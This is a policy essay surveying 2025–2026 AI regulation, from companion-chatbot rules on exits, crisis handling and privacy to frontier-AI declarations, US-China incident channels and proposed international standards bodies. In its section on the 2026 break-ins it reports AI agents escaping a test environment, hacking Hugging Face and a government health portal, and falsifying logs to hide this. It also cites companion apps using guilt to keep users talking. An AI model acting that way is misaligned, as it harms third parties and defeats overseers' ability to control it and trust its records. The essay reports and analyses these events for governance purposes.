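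One of China's less noticed rules has better support. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold them there. Xin describes research from Harvard Business School showing that some companion apps respond to a goodbye with guilt, neediness or hints that the user will miss something, and that this can keep people talking. A tester can check compliance by saying goodbye in a hundred different ways and recording how the chatbot responds. People who disagree about how much chatbot use is healthy can still support the rule if they agree that users should be able to stop when they want to.

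### Free speech and the scope of a ban

Trade groups have sued over American online safety laws, arguing that a state may not label speech addictive and then regulate access to it. This argument is strongest against rules on what a chatbot may discuss, and weaker against product design rules, such as requiring a working way to end the chat or a notice that the user is talking to software. The Florida judge in Garcia's case similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas it expresses. Crisis rules fall somewhere in between, because they require a company to control what its chatbot says about suicide.

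Vague wording might lead a cautious company to block a whole subject. SB 243, for example, requires a protocol to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", but doesn't specify how a company should treat a novel, a history lesson or a grieving parent. Drafters could avoid this problem by naming what they want to prevent, such as encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it. They could also include questions that the chatbot must not refuse, as China's general test for AI services does.

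In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the products would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quotes his concern that such broad restrictions could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. According to Newsday, the industry warned that the bill would deprive children of tools such as AI tutors. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the veto "deeply disappointing".

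Both sides wanted to prevent the same injuries but disagreed about how much remaining risk to accept. No company can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a harmful answer, so a law that demands a guarantee is effectively a ban. Most states instead require reasonable measures, without stating an acceptable failure rate. Connecticut comes closer to the vetoed bill. From 2027, companies there may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

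### Privacy and the risk of cutting people off

A company has to analyse some of a user's most private messages to detect that the user is suicidal. Wrigley and Hanson warn that such analysis may conflict with privacy laws that require companies to collect little data and obtain consent. Age checks add to the problem because the methods the GUARD Act allows may include government identification. People who fear exposure may hide their distress or move to a service that ignores the rules.

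A code can reduce this risk by limiting what companies do with the information. China's measures generally require the user's consent before a company uses sensitive personal information in conversations to train models or shares conversations with third parties. They also let users delete their chat histories. California's crisis reports must not contain information that identifies users. Such limits would prevent a company from using a conversation about suicide to sell advertising, but they would not satisfy someone who objects to any monitoring or who distrusts the government that can demand the records.

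The most serious objection from the user's point of view is that a crisis rule might take away a lonely person's only confidant. A company worried about lawsuits may end every conversation that mentions suicide. If the chatbot gives a hotline number and then stops replying, that could feel like rejection, particularly to someone who has already tried the hotline. Even a notice that the companion is not human might hurt someone who already knows this and has nobody else to talk to.

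None of the three main laws requires a chatbot to end the conversation. China's draft would have required a human employee to take over when a user explicitly announced a suicide attempt, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* and Xin. The final text omits this requirement. Cost may have been one reason. A service that received 1.2 million such conversations a week would need 15,000 full-time staff if each conversation took half an hour. But Adam Raine's parents complain that ChatGPT continued the conversation through hundreds of flagged messages, so simply continuing is not safe.

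Oregon's law offers a better model. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Clinicians would still have to specify what that means for a chatbot. They could write test conversations in which the user refuses the hotline, returns the next day or hints at a plan without stating it. They would then judge whether the chatbot avoids encouraging suicide, stays supportive and keeps trying to connect the user with a person. The tests should include long conversations as well as single messages, because OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become "less reliable" as a conversation goes on, according to The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

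## Rules against catastrophic harm from frontier AI

Companion chatbots harm people one at a time, but a frontier model might harm thousands at once, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by attacking a hospital network without being asked to. Almost no religion or philosophy approves of releasing engineered diseases, so this looks like an easy subject for people with different values to agree on.

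Governments and companies have signed several texts about catastrophic harm from frontier AI since 2023, but none sets a limit that an inspector could measure. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, have agreed on little more than talking and warning each other when something goes wrong.

### Promises made before 2026

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits.

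At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework stating the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. This is the strictest promise in any of these texts, but each company chooses its own threshold and mostly judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Governments at the summit agreed to work on shared thresholds, but the declarations of 2026 still contain none.

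In September 2025, scientists and public figures published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* quotes their aim of preventing "universally unacceptable risks". The dangers they named ranged from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. "Universally unacceptable" describes engineered pandemics much better than mass unemployment, since governments often accept job losses to gain the benefits of new technology.

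The campaign gave examples of red lines rather than endorsing a particular list. CoinGeek reports that the examples included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on mass surveillance. Leaving the list open probably helped to attract signatures, but it also postponed the difficult work of negotiating specific bans. China and the United States had already agreed in 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A ban on mass surveillance would be much harder to negotiate with governments that practise it. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and governments have not concluded the agreement the campaign asked for.

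### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing.

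Until then, a sceptical minister could treat loss of control as only a prediction. The break-ins had actual victims, including a public service in a country that builds no frontier models. They did for AI policy some of what the Brockton explosion had done for boiler policy, although the known damage was to computer systems and private data rather than people's bodies.

Company leaders also changed their public position. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Days earlier, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade at more than 10%. Few governments adopted that estimate, but governments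 could no longer dismiss the worry as one held only by the industry's critics.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They mentioned AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real systems without permission, and they made three requests:

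- Companies should develop open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside Germany and Denmark, so support came from several political and religious traditions. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the text, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

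But the signatories were mostly asking other people to accept limits, since most of the companies that would have to do the testing are American or Chinese and neither government signed. Britain and France were also missing at the launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds that would trigger action. The statement also does not ask anyone to slow down.

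AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought the leaders were asking for the wrong thing. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that society was losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global treaty would take years. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the EU and the US government could already enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His argument about timing is strong, because the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August, and breaking into a computer is not a new kind of wrong when an agent does it. Existing law helps less before an incident, because prosecutors can act only after a break-in.

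### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France held an online meeting with governments and AI companies on 9 November. His office, the Élysée, published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The final list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine companies and nine states. Early reports such as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counted seven companies.

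The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are missing. Only five of the 20 countries behind the original Call for Control signed in Paris. Some of the others may not have been at the meeting, so their absence from the list does not show that they objected.

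The signatories name two kinds of danger. One is misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is a model acting on its own in ways its makers did not intend, up to a loss of control. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses a border.

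The companies' participation made the promises more direct but also weaker. The Call for Control asked for mandatory testing, while developers in Paris agreed to "support" evaluation by outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits few outside testers today could argue that it already complies. All signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little in countries without such standards.

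The promise closest to a safety code is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down a model, even during training or internal use. An inspector could test this by ordering a shutdown and timing it, although the declaration sets no maximum time. The duty covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, which the developer cannot turn off. Several of the signatories publish or host such models. They acknowledge that users can remove a model's safeguards, but do not commit to any particular remedy.

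Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. This could help outsiders, who currently struggle to compare one company's tests with another's. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published another set of principles for responsible AI in Britain, with the major AI companies present, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

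### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

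ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts, which are almost identical. In both, the governments promise another exchange on risks and benefits in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel". The clearest difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The two governments still agreed on a way to warn each other about the technology.

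They will need a common definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would call for notice and what form the notice would take. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested possible triggers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge proposed an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

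Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA confirms that no written statement after the talks included this understanding.

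Without a text, nobody can tell how far the understanding extends. Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and another time to "major" actions, which would exclude most drone strikes. He did not explain what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved, but may not have made a real decision about any of them. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was in writing, covered less, and referred to human control rather than involvement.

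### The texts compared

| Text | Harm named | Duty | Threshold | Verifier | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models | Publish a framework; do not build or release a model whose risks stay intolerable | Each company sets its own | Mainly the company | 16 companies at first | DeepSeek, Alibaba and most other Chinese developers |
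| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, unemployment, rights violations | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Examples only | None named | More than 200 individuals | Governments |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Evading safeguards, unauthorised access, loss of human control | Test before release; share incident reports; explore a UN institution | Mentioned but not defined | Independent evaluators; perhaps the new institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | US, China, Britain, France |
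| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | Disclose risks; be able to shut models down; publish some test results | None | National authorities and outside evaluators, with qualifications | 9 states and 9 companies | US, China, Germany; Google, Meta, xAI |
| US-China statements, September 2026 | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | Hold talks; set up a channel | None | None | US and China | All other countries |
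| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Military operations without human involvement | Keep a human involved | "Major" operations, undefined | None | None; Bessent reported it orally | All other countries |

Hardly anyone disputes the third column in principle, but people disagree about the thresholds and verifiers, the two columns that would turn the texts into a safety code.

### Limits on military AI

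Unlike product rules, which bind companies, limits on weapons bind the governments that write them. At a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, countries considered principles for military AI, including human accountability for weapons, clear chains of command and openness about oversight where possible. Only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed the principles, even though they were not binding, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*.

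France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Officials at the summit described a dilemma in which a country that limits itself may fall behind rivals that don't. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies also made governments hesitate. Neither reason implies that the officials thought unaccountable weapons were acceptable.

UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, ended in November with a similar result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Countries instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

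Campaigners said that most countries supported work on a treaty, and they blamed military powers, mainly Russia but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. Blocking it was easy because the talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons, ratified by 128 countries, whose members decide by consensus. Any one of them can stop a proposal, whereas Codex members can outvote a minority.

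Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s after the same convention failed to produce a ban. Most countries have since joined the landmine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States have not. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise make them less respectable and harder to buy, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced ones.

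### Why warnings are easier than limits

If an AI agent escaped an American company's control and accidentally shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the US government would want the Chinese government to know quickly that this was an accident and not an attack. Sending a warning therefore benefits the country that sends it, and doesn't require that country to admit inspectors or give up any of its lead in AI.

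Security scholars call such steps confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks (2026) traces them to the Cuban Missile Crisis. After the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept it open without having to agree about communism. American leaders used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the centres' work expanded to cyber crises.

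AI could also cause a misunderstanding between countries without hacking into any system. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report in spring 2026 that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during American operations against Iran. Both countries would benefit from a quick way to check such reports, whichever was ahead in AI.

A warning system still has weaknesses. It is voluntary, and Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a similar European arrangement in 2023, after invading Ukraine. A government also has less reason to report an incident that the other side has not noticed, especially if the report would reveal a weakness. The government may not even know about the incident, and Triolo points out that both countries would first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. After the Hugging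 Face break-in, investigators had to work with logs that the agents had falsified.

Slowing down is different because each side could gain by breaking its word. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain by secretly carrying on, *L* what it expects to lose if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. On this calculation alone, it will keep its promise only if the expected loss, *pL*, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − *p*)*G*. Rearranged, this gives:

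*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations if the gain equals the loss, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. Trump told reporters in November that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A government that believes this will estimate *G* to be very high. Fear of its own models would lower that estimate, which may be why the break-ins made talks easier.

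Inspectors would also find AI harder to check than missiles. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or a translation program. According to War on the Rocks, governments also do not want to disclose what their systems can do, and AI's military value is still too uncertain for them to know what they would be giving up. Even nuclear arms control is in trouble, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

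AI companies face the same problem with one another. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for coordination. Fortune (2026) describes a July letter in which AI developers asked for international work on the tools needed to slow down, and reports a widespread belief that a pause would give China the advantage. Developers who want to slow down only if their competitors do too have the same values as they did before the race began, but they lack a way to check on those competitors.

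### A UN convention

At the United Nations on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged countries to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, with details to follow. Garekar (2026) reports Balakrishnan's reasons in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and, once it leaves the neighbourhood, traffic lights that everyone understands the same way. He wanted testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene. He also argued that rules will last only if every state, including those without advanced models, has a meaningful stake in them.

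Including every country makes sense because an AI agent can break into a computer in any of them, but global agreements can be slow. Governments adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first binding emissions targets did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified them. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". Guterres is more hopeful, and in November he asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

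China has meanwhile set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It has 38 member countries and focuses on helping developing countries build and use AI, as Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* explains. It offers those countries a stake, but its main purpose is to spread the technology rather than limit it.

### A standards body with a grey list

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little chance of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI for now. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, he instead proposes a new international body for AI standards, modelled on bodies in finance, aviation and shipping.

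Actualno's *"Grey list" for AI, as with money laundering* describes an international body that would publish safety standards for states to write into their own laws and certify the states that complied. Governments could create the body within months through a declaration at a summit. Certified states would trade AI technology only with one another. The proposed standards include a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, third-party safety assessments, and strict oversight of AI systems that improve themselves.

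Under Trager's proposal, this body would check whether governments regulate their companies properly and leave the companies to national regulators, so foreign officials would not need to see a model's inner workings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Støre had compared the institution in the Call for Control to that agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

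His main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on grey or black lists, which makes banks reluctant to do business there. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Pressure from buyers and insurers similarly pushed manufacturers of boilers and electrical goods to follow safety standards.

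The comparison is weakest on economic power. The countries that founded the task force had many of the world's most important banks, so other countries had much to lose from being excluded. In AI, the two largest suppliers might be the ones that refuse to join, and members would then have to give up the best models or drop the rule. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, as summarised by PYMNTS, think countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could together make the threat of exclusion credible by admitting only models that had passed pre-release tests and independent audits. Success would depend on whether the companies needed those customers more than the customers needed the models. Members would still have to define a "serious" biological risk.

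### Washington's objection

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements and "we have to watch it". According to Perfil, the reasoning behind this policy is that regulation slows innovation and the United States must not fall behind China.

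Trump's administration does sign international agreements about AI when they serve that aim. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains and infrastructure behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Trump has also said that the United States and China could establish safeguards together, because he regards them as the only leading players.

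Washington also does not object to every limit on American companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of what it could do. Washington's objection to a global institution therefore seems to be mainly about who decides, since such an institution would give a say to rivals and to countries that build no frontier models.

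This is a serious argument against a slowdown that other countries might not observe, but a much weaker one against shared tests or incident reports, which would reduce the US lead only slightly. Dealing only with China also leaves out most of the people at risk. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health portal, but Australia has no part in the US-China channel, and the September statements would not oblige either government to warn it.
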